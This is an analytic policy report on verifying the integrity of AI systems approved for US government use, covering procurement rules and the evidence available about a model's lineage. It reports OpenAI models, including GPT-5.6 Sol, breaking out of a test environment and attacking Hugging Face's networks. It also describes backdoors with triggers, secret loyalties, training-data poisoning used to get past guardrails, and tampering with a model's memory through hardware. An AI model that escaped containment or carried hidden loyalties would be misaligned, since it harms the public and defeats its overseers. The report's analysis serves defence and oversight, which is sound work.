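# Approving AI systems for government use: what each form of evidence can verify, and whether trust passes from the tools that built them

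## What an approving body needs to know about an AI system

Governments use AI systems for much of the same work as other large organisations, such as summarising documents and writing software, and for work that only governments do, such as military targeting and intelligence analysis. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites an analysis in which the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Such use first requires approval, which here means an official decision that a government body may use a given system for a given purpose.

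The decision to approve an AI system depends on whether it is competent, whether it is secure against outsiders, and whether it has integrity. These properties are easy to confuse because a failure of any of them can look the same to the user, who gets a wrong answer.

Competence is the familiar concern. In spring 2026, a false, AI-assisted intelligence report about a purported Chinese ship carrying nuclear components almost led the US military to board it, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries CNN's reporting. There was no suggestion that anyone had tampered with the AI.

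Security concerns what an unauthorized person could do to the system. The same article describes an attack in which Eclypsium, a hardware security firm, accessed a server's memory and altered the model running there. The altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but the attacker needed access to the right network and certain protections had to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that strong memory protections can block the attack.

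Integrity is freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that alter what a system does. Banerjee and Aarne take the word from information security, where it stands beside confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping the system running). The definition covers an unauthorised change by an intruder. It also covers a change that a chief executive orders and only a small circle knows about, even if it breaks no access rule. A system can therefore lack integrity even when all its access controls work, because someone with legitimate access misused it.

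Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, uses "integrity" more broadly, counting honest errors in data as integrity failures. His argument for putting integrity ahead of accuracy also holds in the narrower sense. Trade negotiators cannot rely on an AI adviser, however accurate, without some assurance that a foreign power has not tampered with it. High accuracy may even help the attacker, since people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Integrity in the narrow sense is the subject here, and competence and security are covered only where they bear on it.

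### How a model comes by its behaviour

A current AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a large set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the stages. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but no particular use. Fine-tuning trains the base model further for a specific use, for instance on a collection of radiological images. Some of the fine-tuning data may be synthetic, meaning that an algorithm, often another AI model, generated it. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, usually larger, model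 by learning from its outputs.

The finished model then becomes part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights for anyone to download.

Nobody in this process writes down what the model should do in each case, so a reviewer cannot check it the usual way, by reading its instructions. Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. If one of them sends a copy of every confidential file to an outside address, a competent reviewer who reaches that line can see what it does and when. (Reviewers miss things, and a skilled programmer can disguise them, but the instruction is there to find.) A model's weights are a list of numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models. A rule such as "leave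 out the complaint if the letter concerns this firm" might sit in a handful of weights or be spread over millions, with nothing to identify it to a reader. An agency with a full copy of the weights can run the model on any document and see what happens, but it cannot tell from reading the weights what would happen with documents it did not try. Techniques for interpreting a model's internal activity provide some of this information, with mixed results so far.

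Suppose a contractor offers an agency an assistant that sorts and summarises documents. The contractor fine-tuned another company's open-weight base model on text generated by a second model. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software with little supervision, wrote the code that connects the assistant to the agency's files. The assistant runs in a cloud service that the government has already authorised, but that authorisation covers the hosting, not the model's history. This arrangement is not unusual, yet at least five organisations have contributed to the product (the publisher of the base model, the developers of the second model and of the coding agent, the contractor and the cloud provider), and the agency may have a contract with only one or two of them.

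### The faults to exclude

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, and ordinary performance tests tend to catch it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. They list three kinds of subversion, from easiest to hardest to detect: systematic ideological bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

A model with an ideological bias, such as Banerjee and Aarne's example of sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, favors the same side whenever a relevant subject comes up. Evaluators can therefore find the bias by repeatedly asking politically sensitive questions. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would have been, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that any official verdict on neutrality invites political dispute.

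A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a string of characters, or signs that the model is working on a government agency's code. A coding model could introduce subtle vulnerabilities only into government software, or a drone could fail to engage any target that carries a certain mark. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and an evaluator who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Simple cases exist outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, which gave users a way past the model's safety guardrails.

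*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secret loyalty as an AI system's disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, put there on purpose and not disclosed to the system's operators, auditors or users. The paper calls this actor the principal. The definition excludes a loyalty that the developer documents openly, since the public can read about it and object. It also excludes bad aims that a model picks up by accident in training, because there is no principal behind them.

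Purpose is hard to verify in practice because a model's outputs can show that it favours someone but not that anyone intended it to. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the individual was Musk. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but users would have received the same answers if someone had planned it.

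Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises (Forethought is a research organisation that has published much of the work on this threat). Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker fixed in advance to a continuous reading of the situation by the model. Action breadth runs from one prearranged action to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. In the agency's document assistant, the four extremes might look like this:

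| | One prearranged action | Actions of the model's own choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only on a narrow trigger** | A certain reference number in a file makes the assistant omit any mention of a lawsuit | The same number sets the assistant to help the principal in whatever way the file allows |
| **Active whenever an opening appears** | Any summary that touches the principal's business gains the same reassuring sentence | The assistant weighs every file for a chance to help, and shifts emphasis, order or omissions to suit |

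The top left cell describes something that is both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" only for something close to the bottom right cell, so the term does not always have the same meaning in the two publications. For an investigator, the trigger distinguishes the cells. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a trigger gives investigators a pattern to reconstruct, while a model that serves its principal continuously, based on its own reading of each situation, gives them none.

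It is unsettled how near the broad kinds of secret loyalty are. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models and get them past audits that rely only on questions and answers. Banerjee's later essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for catastrophic harm. The principal must be able to train in the intended loyalty without causing conspicuous misbehaviour elsewhere, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Banerjee thinks that the training condition already holds or nearly does, that concealment is the least certain, and that capability will arrive when AI systems can do AI research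 on their own.

Those are conditions for catastrophe. But an assistant would need far less to slant its summaries of tender documents towards one bidder, and an approving body would want to rule that out too.

### Why government use raises the stakes

A private firm with a subverted assistant may lose money or secrets. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why the same fault inside a government could do more harm. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse state power has always needed soldiers and civil servants to follow orders, and these people can refuse. Replacing them with AI systems removes the need to win them over. A leader could openly install systems loyal to him alone, or someone could covertly install systems that appear to serve the institution but serve a hidden principal. A third danger is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems, which would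 also help them plant loyalties that nobody else can detect. Hidden loyalties in AI systems can do more damage than a human spy because a whole workforce can be copied from a few compromised systems.

According to that argument, secretly loyal systems inside an AI company can pass their loyalty on to the successors they help build. The best time to catch it may therefore be long before any ministry sees a product. If a ministry first examines a system when buying it, earlier systems may already have prepared it for that examination.

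All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 and widely deployed in armies and ministries, as Forethought acknowledges, but some of the human checks are already at issue. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and cites reports that Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, assisted with military targeting against Iran. It adds that such uses get little outside oversight, because contracts often forbid the company to keep any data and legislatures often lack access. Fewer people would therefore be in a position to notice a hidden fault. Such a fault could do damage even without a coup, for instance if intelligence analysts' tools consistently underrated an adversary, which is one of Banerjee and Aarne's examples.

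### Who might plant a hidden fault

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. States have money, knowledge of undisclosed software vulnerabilities and the patience to recruit staff inside a company. Their main deterrent is the diplomatic damage that exposure would cause. They can also attack from a distance by posting text on the public internet in the hope that it will enter a pre-training dataset, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the effect they want.

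Most fine-tuning data is private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, but an insider can study the filters first and target the attack better. Banerjee notes that later training may wear away a planted loyalty, so an attack is most likely to succeed in the last training step. For the document assistant, that step is the contractor's fine-tuning, which probably gets less scrutiny than the well-known base model.

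A company's leaders face fewer obstacles than other insiders. They can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Sources differ on how to rank them. *AI-Enabled Coups* puts the leaders of AI projects above foreign adversaries as a source of secret loyalties, while Banerjee's later essay names company leadership and states together. The ranking affects which evidence is worth having, because a developer's signed records protect well against outsiders but rather poorly against the people who control the signing.

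The government's own officials also belong on the list, since a head of state or a minister may want systems that favour him. This is awkward for an approving body that answers to the same government.

The remaining possible source of tampering is another AI system. A model with aims of its own could tamper with its successor's training, and a compromised model could pass on a fault that someone else planted. In the agency's case, both the second model and the coding agent had the opportunity to do this.

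Banerjee and Aarne add terrorist groups, which they expect to manage only crude poisoning of public data, and they largely discount criminals, for whom ransomware pays better. Discounting criminals makes sense for attacks on the most advanced general models, but less so for an assistant that reads tenders, where a bidder might gain a great deal from one small bias. Banerjee's essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if one counts every insider with access to training at the leading companies. That list is short enough for evaluators to test a model for loyalty to each name. But these are rough personal figures made with the leading AI companies in mind, and an agency would have to add whoever stands to profit from its own decisions.

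### Verifying a property and trusting a source

An agency verifies a property when it does the check itself, and trusts a source when it accepts the source's word or records for something it has not checked. The simplest check available to the agency is to compute a hash of the base model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash the publisher gives. A match verifies that the agency has the file the publisher released, but the agency is still trusting that the file was sound when it was released.

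Similarly, testing the assistant on ten thousand documents verifies only what it did with those documents. The agency wants to know that no document anywhere would trigger hidden behaviour, which no finite number of trials can verify. Examining the weights directly also relies on a source. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten of a model's units, a technique not yet seen in real attacks. They concluded that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

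An agency can trust an AI system's developers without being naive. Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which grows from knowing someone's character and reputation, from social trust, which lets strangers rely on each other because laws and security technologies make cheating difficult. No agency can know every engineer behind a system, so most of its trust has to be social, supported by contract penalties, tamper-evident logs and background checks. Every approval therefore combines verification with trust, and it helps to ask what each piece of evidence verifies and whom the agency must trust for the rest.

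An approving body can get evidence about an AI system's integrity from four sources. The first is records of who made each part of the system, from what and with which tools. The approver infers that the system is sound because its makers are known and its components are sound. The second is open inspection, in which outsiders examine the published code, data and weights and, at best, rebuild the system themselves. The third is testing the finished model for hidden behaviour, by studying its responses or its internal workings, regardless of how it was made. The fourth is assurance from vetted people who built or checked the system, which depends on their honesty and independence.

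Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means confining and monitoring a system on the assumption that it may be compromised. Control limits the damage a hidden fault can do but is not evidence that the fault is absent, so it belongs in an approval as a condition of use. The agency with the document assistant might well want it, because the agency could have a matching hash for the base model, a clean test report and security clearances for the contractor's engineers, and still know nothing about the model that generated the training text.

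## How governments approve AI systems now

In the US government, several offices share responsibility for approving AI models for official use. One programme certifies the cloud service that a model runs on, an official in each agency accepts the risk of using it, contracting officers set conditions for the supplier, and other officials can bar a supplier altogether. Most of these rules grew out of cloud security and procurement law, so the evidence is mainly about where government data goes and who can access it. An agency that wanted to buy the document assistant would meet the rules in roughly that order.

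### Certifying the service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, saves agencies from each having to inspect the same cloud service. According to the White House policy memo on FedRAMP, outside assessors and agencies evaluate a service against a common baseline of security controls, such as limits on who can log in as an administrator. By the time of the memo, agencies had reused existing authorisations hundreds of times across more than 300 services.

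A newer track called FedRAMP 20x relies more on automated checks and key security indicators. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) covers whether the provider keeps reviewing its security training, including the training of engineers in secure software delivery. Good training might make it harder for an outsider to trick an engineer into giving up access to the model's weights, but it doesn't affect what the model learned before it was loaded onto the server.

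FedRAMP uses the word "integrity" mostly about data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that providers must now report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. They no longer have to report incidents with only a "potential" effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an intruder altered a model so that its summaries favoured one bidder, but left every stored file unchanged, the provider might argue that the customer's data was intact and that it had nothing to report. The agency could reply that the summaries are its data too, and would probably have the stronger argument, but someone would first have to notice the bias.

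Each agency must authorise a FedRAMP-certified service before using it. An authorising official in the agency reviews the evidence and, if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, signs a letter called an authority to operate. Under the draft rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), the agency must then send FedRAMP a copy. The official may ask for more than the standard package, including tests of the model, but the package is meant to save agencies that extra work. When its products were certified in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) advertised that agencies could review the evidence "without starting from scratch".

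Some AI systems never go through FedRAMP. Many uses are exempt, especially applications built for one agency that others could not reuse, and FedRAMP's guidance lets each agency decide whether its own use is in scope. A bespoke assistant built on a certified cloud service could well be out of scope. The authorising official would then have the certificate for the cloud service and whatever evidence the contractor provides for the assistant.

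### Conditions in the contract

Different officials handle the purchase itself, and the model's answers start to matter at this stage, though mainly for political bias. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-26-04, which turned the order into purchasing instructions.

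The agency decides whether a model complies, largely from the vendor's documents. The vendor supplies an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document that briefly describes how the model was made, what it is for and where it fails. Agencies can ask for more detail about training and evaluation, but OMB advises them not to demand sensitive technical data such as the weights. Of the kinds of subversion that Banerjee and Aarne describe, M-26-04 deals only with ideological bias. A vendor could supply all of these materials, even in good faith, for a model with a backdoor.

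GSA's own contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, goes further. It came out on 28 September 2026 and became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it applies before the formal rulemaking is complete. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. A contractor's internal use of AI is normally exempt.

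The clause gives the government the right to examine the model itself. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the wording, which allows the government to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The clause doesn't require assessments, so an agency that never runs one has broken no rule. Automated assessments are also much more likely to expose a consistent ideological lean than a backdoor.

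Some critics worry about how officials will use this power. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test models for bias but says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause's language on accuracy and objectivity to pressure a vendor, although he considers the final version much less open to abuse than the drafts. Their concern also matters for integrity, because officials who want a system that favours them would have some leverage over whoever trains it if they could suspend a model for its opinions.

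The clause also imposes duties on subcontractors, but only those that handle government data. GSA's June draft had assigned duties by role, so a company could be covered just for having developed a model. Industry objected, and Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote in a comment that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

Andrews has a good case on confidentiality, since a company that never receives government data cannot leak it, but the reasoning fails for integrity, because a developer can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and publish the weights without ever seeing a government file. The contractor's duty to vet its subcontractors has the same limit. Will reports that the standard is now "best efforts", while The Legal 500 describes it as due diligence, which a contractor can show through subcontractors' attestations and existing FedRAMP or audit material.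 On either account, the contractor is checking whether the subcontractor can handle government data properly.

The clause treats foreign influence separately. The Legal 500 says that a contractor may have to disclose modifications by foreign governments, and that a contractor using someone else's model may depend on the model's provider to report them. A provider hiding such a change would presumably not report it. The clause also contains requirements on foreign control, which contractors do not have to pass down to fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Models with only their weights published get no exception. GSA seems to assume that outsiders can check a model if they have its data and code, but not from the weights alone. The assumption about weights is well founded, but publishing the data and code helps only if someone actually does the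 checking.

### Testing before release

Neither FedRAMP nor the contract rules require the government to test a model before it goes on sale. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a way to do so for a limited purpose. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

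Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

The benchmark measures what a model could do in the hands of a hacker. An approving body can learn little about integrity from it, because a model could be secretly loyal to someone or serve its users faithfully whatever its score. Early access would be useful for other tests, since government experts would have the model for a month, but the order does not direct them to look for hidden behaviour.

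The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that participating companies could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave). Questions about training data would help most with integrity. Under a separate presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, national security agencies must ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". To meet that standard, the agencies would need evidence about the model itself, and they will have to work out what evidence is enough.

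Developers may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That June, OpenAI postponed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the request of federal officials. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, suggested that the episode showed the review was not really voluntary.

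### New models under an old authorisation

GPT-5.6 is a useful case because the government examined it and bought it within the same few weeks, through separate channels.

OpenAI obtained FedRAMP certification at the Moderate level, which allows controlled but unclassified information, on 27 April 2026. It covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the interface programmers use to access OpenAI's models. The most powerful model OpenAI named at the time was GPT-5.5. In late June the company announced the GPT-5.6 series, which has three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about 20 vetted partners had access at first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions, according to Outlook Business'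 *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, which cites a Reuters report. The Commerce Department then cleared the series for wide release.

The public release followed on 9 July. Federal customers got the models a day later, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The spokesperson and a second source said the models became available under OpenAI's existing certified product. The second source said certifications "apply to the cloud service offering", meaning ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming interface, and not to any particular model. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, likewise lists all "flagship" GPT models from the commercial programming interface as available, without naming each one.

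Until February 2026, a provider had to ask the government's permission before making a significant change to a certified service. FedRAMP then announced in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that providers could adopt a notification process instead, and OpenAI said in April that it would use this process to add features. Under the current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider decides what type of change it is making. It must give advance notice of a "transformative" change, which alters the risk of the service or requires extensive new security work. An "adaptive" change needs only a notice afterwards. FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services.

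The GSA clause treats the same event quite differently:

| Rule | Event | When the provider or contractor gives notice |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, adaptive change | A new model in an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after the change |
| FedRAMP, transformative change | A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way | 30 business days before, again 10 business days before, and after completion |
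| GSA clause | Adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days before |
| GSA clause | A material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Within 7 calendar days |
| GSA clause | The model's provider retires it | Within 5 business days of the provider's own notice |

Nextgov/FCW did not report how OpenAI classified GPT-5.6, but FedRAMP's example closely fits GPT-5.6. The current rules were still optional for existing services in July 2026, so OpenAI may have used an earlier version of the process.

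FedRAMP's approach makes sense for cloud security. The new weights sit on the same servers behind the same access controls, so repeating the whole assessment would mostly produce the same findings. But an agency that relies on the model's answers now gets them from different weights. What it learned about GPT-5.5, from its own tests or from months of use, is evidence about the old weights.

Public accounts show that the Commerce Department examined the model once, but not that anyone in government re-examined the certified service. The Commerce Department was deciding whether to allow the public release of GPT-5.6, not whether the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could rely on the model's summaries. Officials wanted to find hazards such as help with cyberattacks, and worried that China or Russia might exploit the model, according to Outlook Business. All HHS staff got access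 to several of the models in late July. HHS may have run its own tests first, but Nextgov/FCW's sources did not mention any.

That same month, a group of OpenAI models that included GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told a conference on 23 July that he did not want companies with that approach to information security in the federal marketplace. The models remained available to agencies. Waterman was criticising how developers secure their tests, which is a fair subject for a security programme. But the incident was also evidence about how the models behave, and FedRAMP's process has no obvious place for such evidence.

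Under the GSA clause, a one-day delay would have been hard to achieve. To offer agencies GPT-5.6 on 10 July, a contractor would have had to give notice by 10 June, about two weeks before OpenAI unveiled the model. A month's notice would give an agency time to test a new model itself, if the supplier also provided early access. It is less clear which agencies will benefit, because FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* describes an agreement that GSA made in September, before the clause became mandatory, and contracting officers may choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. Its announcement of the new deal named GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet public when the service won its certification.

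### Excluding a supplier

The government can also refuse a system because of who made it, mainly under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. A council of several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation, which the council does not publish. If an order follows, the supplier has 60 days after notice of it to appeal to a federal court. The first order came in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss data protection company.

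DeepSeek was the first prominent AI developer to face such an order. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026, and it took effect that day, but the notice did not appear in the Federal Register until 20 October. (One news report, CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter to 26 June.) Agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), so the deadline was about 22 September, four weeks before publication. The agencies had presumably received the order by then, but a contractor that relied on the Federal Register would have learned of it only after the deadline.

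The order's exclusion part stops civilian agencies from buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. Its removal part also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that the order may cover software from outside vendors. Contractors to civilian agencies must make a reasonable inquiry that extends to their subcontractors, and report anything they find within three business days. Separate orders cover national security systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) finds that the civilian order reaches further than the military and intelligence ones because it includes products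 developed using DeepSeek implementations.

It is unclear how far "developed using" extends. The phrase plainly covers an application that sends its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, and most likely covers a product built on a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek's weights. Distillation is harder to classify, because a contractor that trained a US model on text generated by a DeepSeek model would have used DeepSeek to develop a product that contains no DeepSeek code or weights. A strict reading would require removing that product, while a narrower one would not count a set of training examples as an "implementation". A cautious contractor would follow the strict reading if it knew where its training text came from.

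DHS based the order mostly on concerns about data. It pointed out that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, collects personal information when users open accounts, and could give the Chinese government what federal employees type. These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's own app, but they do not apply to a copy of the weights on an American server with no connection to China. DHS also claimed that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but according to IBTimes UK, the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds a warning that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is true to some degree of every language model.

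The argument for removing third-party products must therefore be that a state with power over the developer could have directed it to plant a fault in the weights, and that nobody can rule this out by inspection. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to other Chinese developers. CyberScoop reports that the order names only DeepSeek, although officials have raised similar concerns about Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

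In early March 2026, the Pentagon used a similar power against an American company when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation followed a dispute over contract terms, in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In court, the government argued that a supplier with such reservations might disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the government was punishing it for its public position.

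On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. But on 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate procurement law while Anthropic's challenge to it continued. Neither ruling settled whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

Whatever its motives, the government was claiming that the supplier could change what the system does without the user's consent, which is a claim about integrity. Engineers can check part of this claim by establishing who can replace the weights on a given server and whether the operator would notice. They cannot check in the same way what Anthropic might train into the next version, which the Pentagon would receive as an update. The two exceptions are not a hidden loyalty, because Anthropic stated them openly and the Pentagon objected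 to them.

### The UK and Australia

Australia divides the work much as the United States does. Assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, examine a cloud service against the government's Information Security Manual. An authorising officer in the agency that wants to use the service, rather than the assessors, then decides whether to accept the risk, based on their report. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, the second version of which took effect in December 2025, adds duties that apply to the use rather than the service. For uses within its scope, an agency must name an accountable owner and assess the likely impact. A direction of 4 February 2025 also required government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems, almost eighteen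 months before the United States acted against DeepSeek across its civilian agencies.

The UK puts more weight on publication. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, central government departments publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The record covers who supplied the tool, how it works, what data went into it and what risks the department identified. The public can learn more about a model from a British record than from an American listing of certified cloud services. But the department fills in the record itself, largely from what the supplier tells it, and could do so truthfully even if the model had a backdoor. An internal tool that only summarises tender documents for officials might not need a record.

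The UK also has a government body, the AI Security Institute, that tests advanced models before release by agreement with their developers. As in the United States, this testing is separate from the decision to buy.

### The document assistant under the American rules

Suppose a civilian US agency buys the document assistant through GSA. An assessor has already examined the cloud service, so the agency can reuse that evidence. If the agency decides that the assistant itself is a bespoke application outside FedRAMP, its authorising official reviews who can log in, what the system records and whether the contractor fixes known vulnerabilities. The AI coding agent's code probably goes through the same automated scans as any other code. Those scans look for common mistakes and would be less likely to find a deliberate omission that resembles ordinary program logic.

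Under M-26-04, the contractor provides a model card and can take most of it from the publisher of the base model. The GSA clause binds the contractor directly, and applies to the cloud provider to the extent that it handles government data. The publisher of the base model has no such duties, because the contractor downloaded the weights and the publisher never handles government files. The developer of the second model, which generated the training text, has no such duties either. Nor does the developer of the coding agent, unless the agent keeps working inside the agency's system after delivery. Apart from the contractor, these three organisations had the most influence over how the assistant behaves.

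The DeepSeek order could make the second model relevant again. If it was a DeepSeek model, the contractor may have to report the assistant and the agency may have to remove it, but the order does not apply to Alibaba's Qwen models. If the training text came from a data broker, the contractor may not know which model wrote it, and a "reasonable inquiry" might produce only the broker's own statement. Signed records of what went into each training step would help identify the model, but only if the contractor already has them.

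The NSA may have measured the base model's hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, if the publisher volunteered the model. The contractor then fine-tuned the model, producing different weights that the government first sees when the contractor delivers the product.

At that point the agency could use its right under the GSA clause to test the assistant. It would probably use a standard set of questions about politics and factual accuracy, which the assistant could easily pass. To find a bias towards one bidder, the agency would have to give the assistant tender documents that differ only in the bidder's name and compare the summaries. To find a backdoor triggered by a reference number, it would have to know the number or guess it by chance. The authorising official can sign without either test and without anyone having read the text that the second model wrote.

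## Lineage: approving a system by how it was made

Even if nobody can read a hidden bias out of the document assistant's weights, the agency may be able to find out where the weights came from. A lineage claim is a chain of statements of one form: under this organisation's control, this process turned these inputs into this output. Each output becomes an input to a later step, so the chain runs from raw data to the system on the agency's server. For the document assistant it looks like this:

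| Output | Inputs | Process | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Web pages, books and code | Pre-training | The publisher of the base model |
| Training text | The second model and a set of prompts | Text generation | The contractor, or a data broker |
| Fine-tuned weights | Base weights and training text | Fine-tuning | The contractor, on rented chips |
| Connecting code | The contractor's specification and the coding agent | Code generation, review and compilation | The contractor |
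| Running assistant | Fine-tuned weights and connecting code | Installation on a server | The cloud provider |

The chain also branches, because the second model and the coding agent each have their own chain. The contractor probably knows little about either one.

To approve the assistant on this basis, an official needs the statements to be true and the web pages and prompts at the start of the chain to be sound. Good records help a great deal in checking the statements, but they are almost no help in checking the web pages and prompts. This is easy to forget when a file has a valid signature.

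### Hashes, signatures and linked records

The contractor starts by hashing the file of fine-tuned weights. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256, so if the agency hashes the delivered file and gets the same result as the contractor, it has the contractor's file. But an intruder who can replace the file on a download page can probably replace the hash posted next to it.

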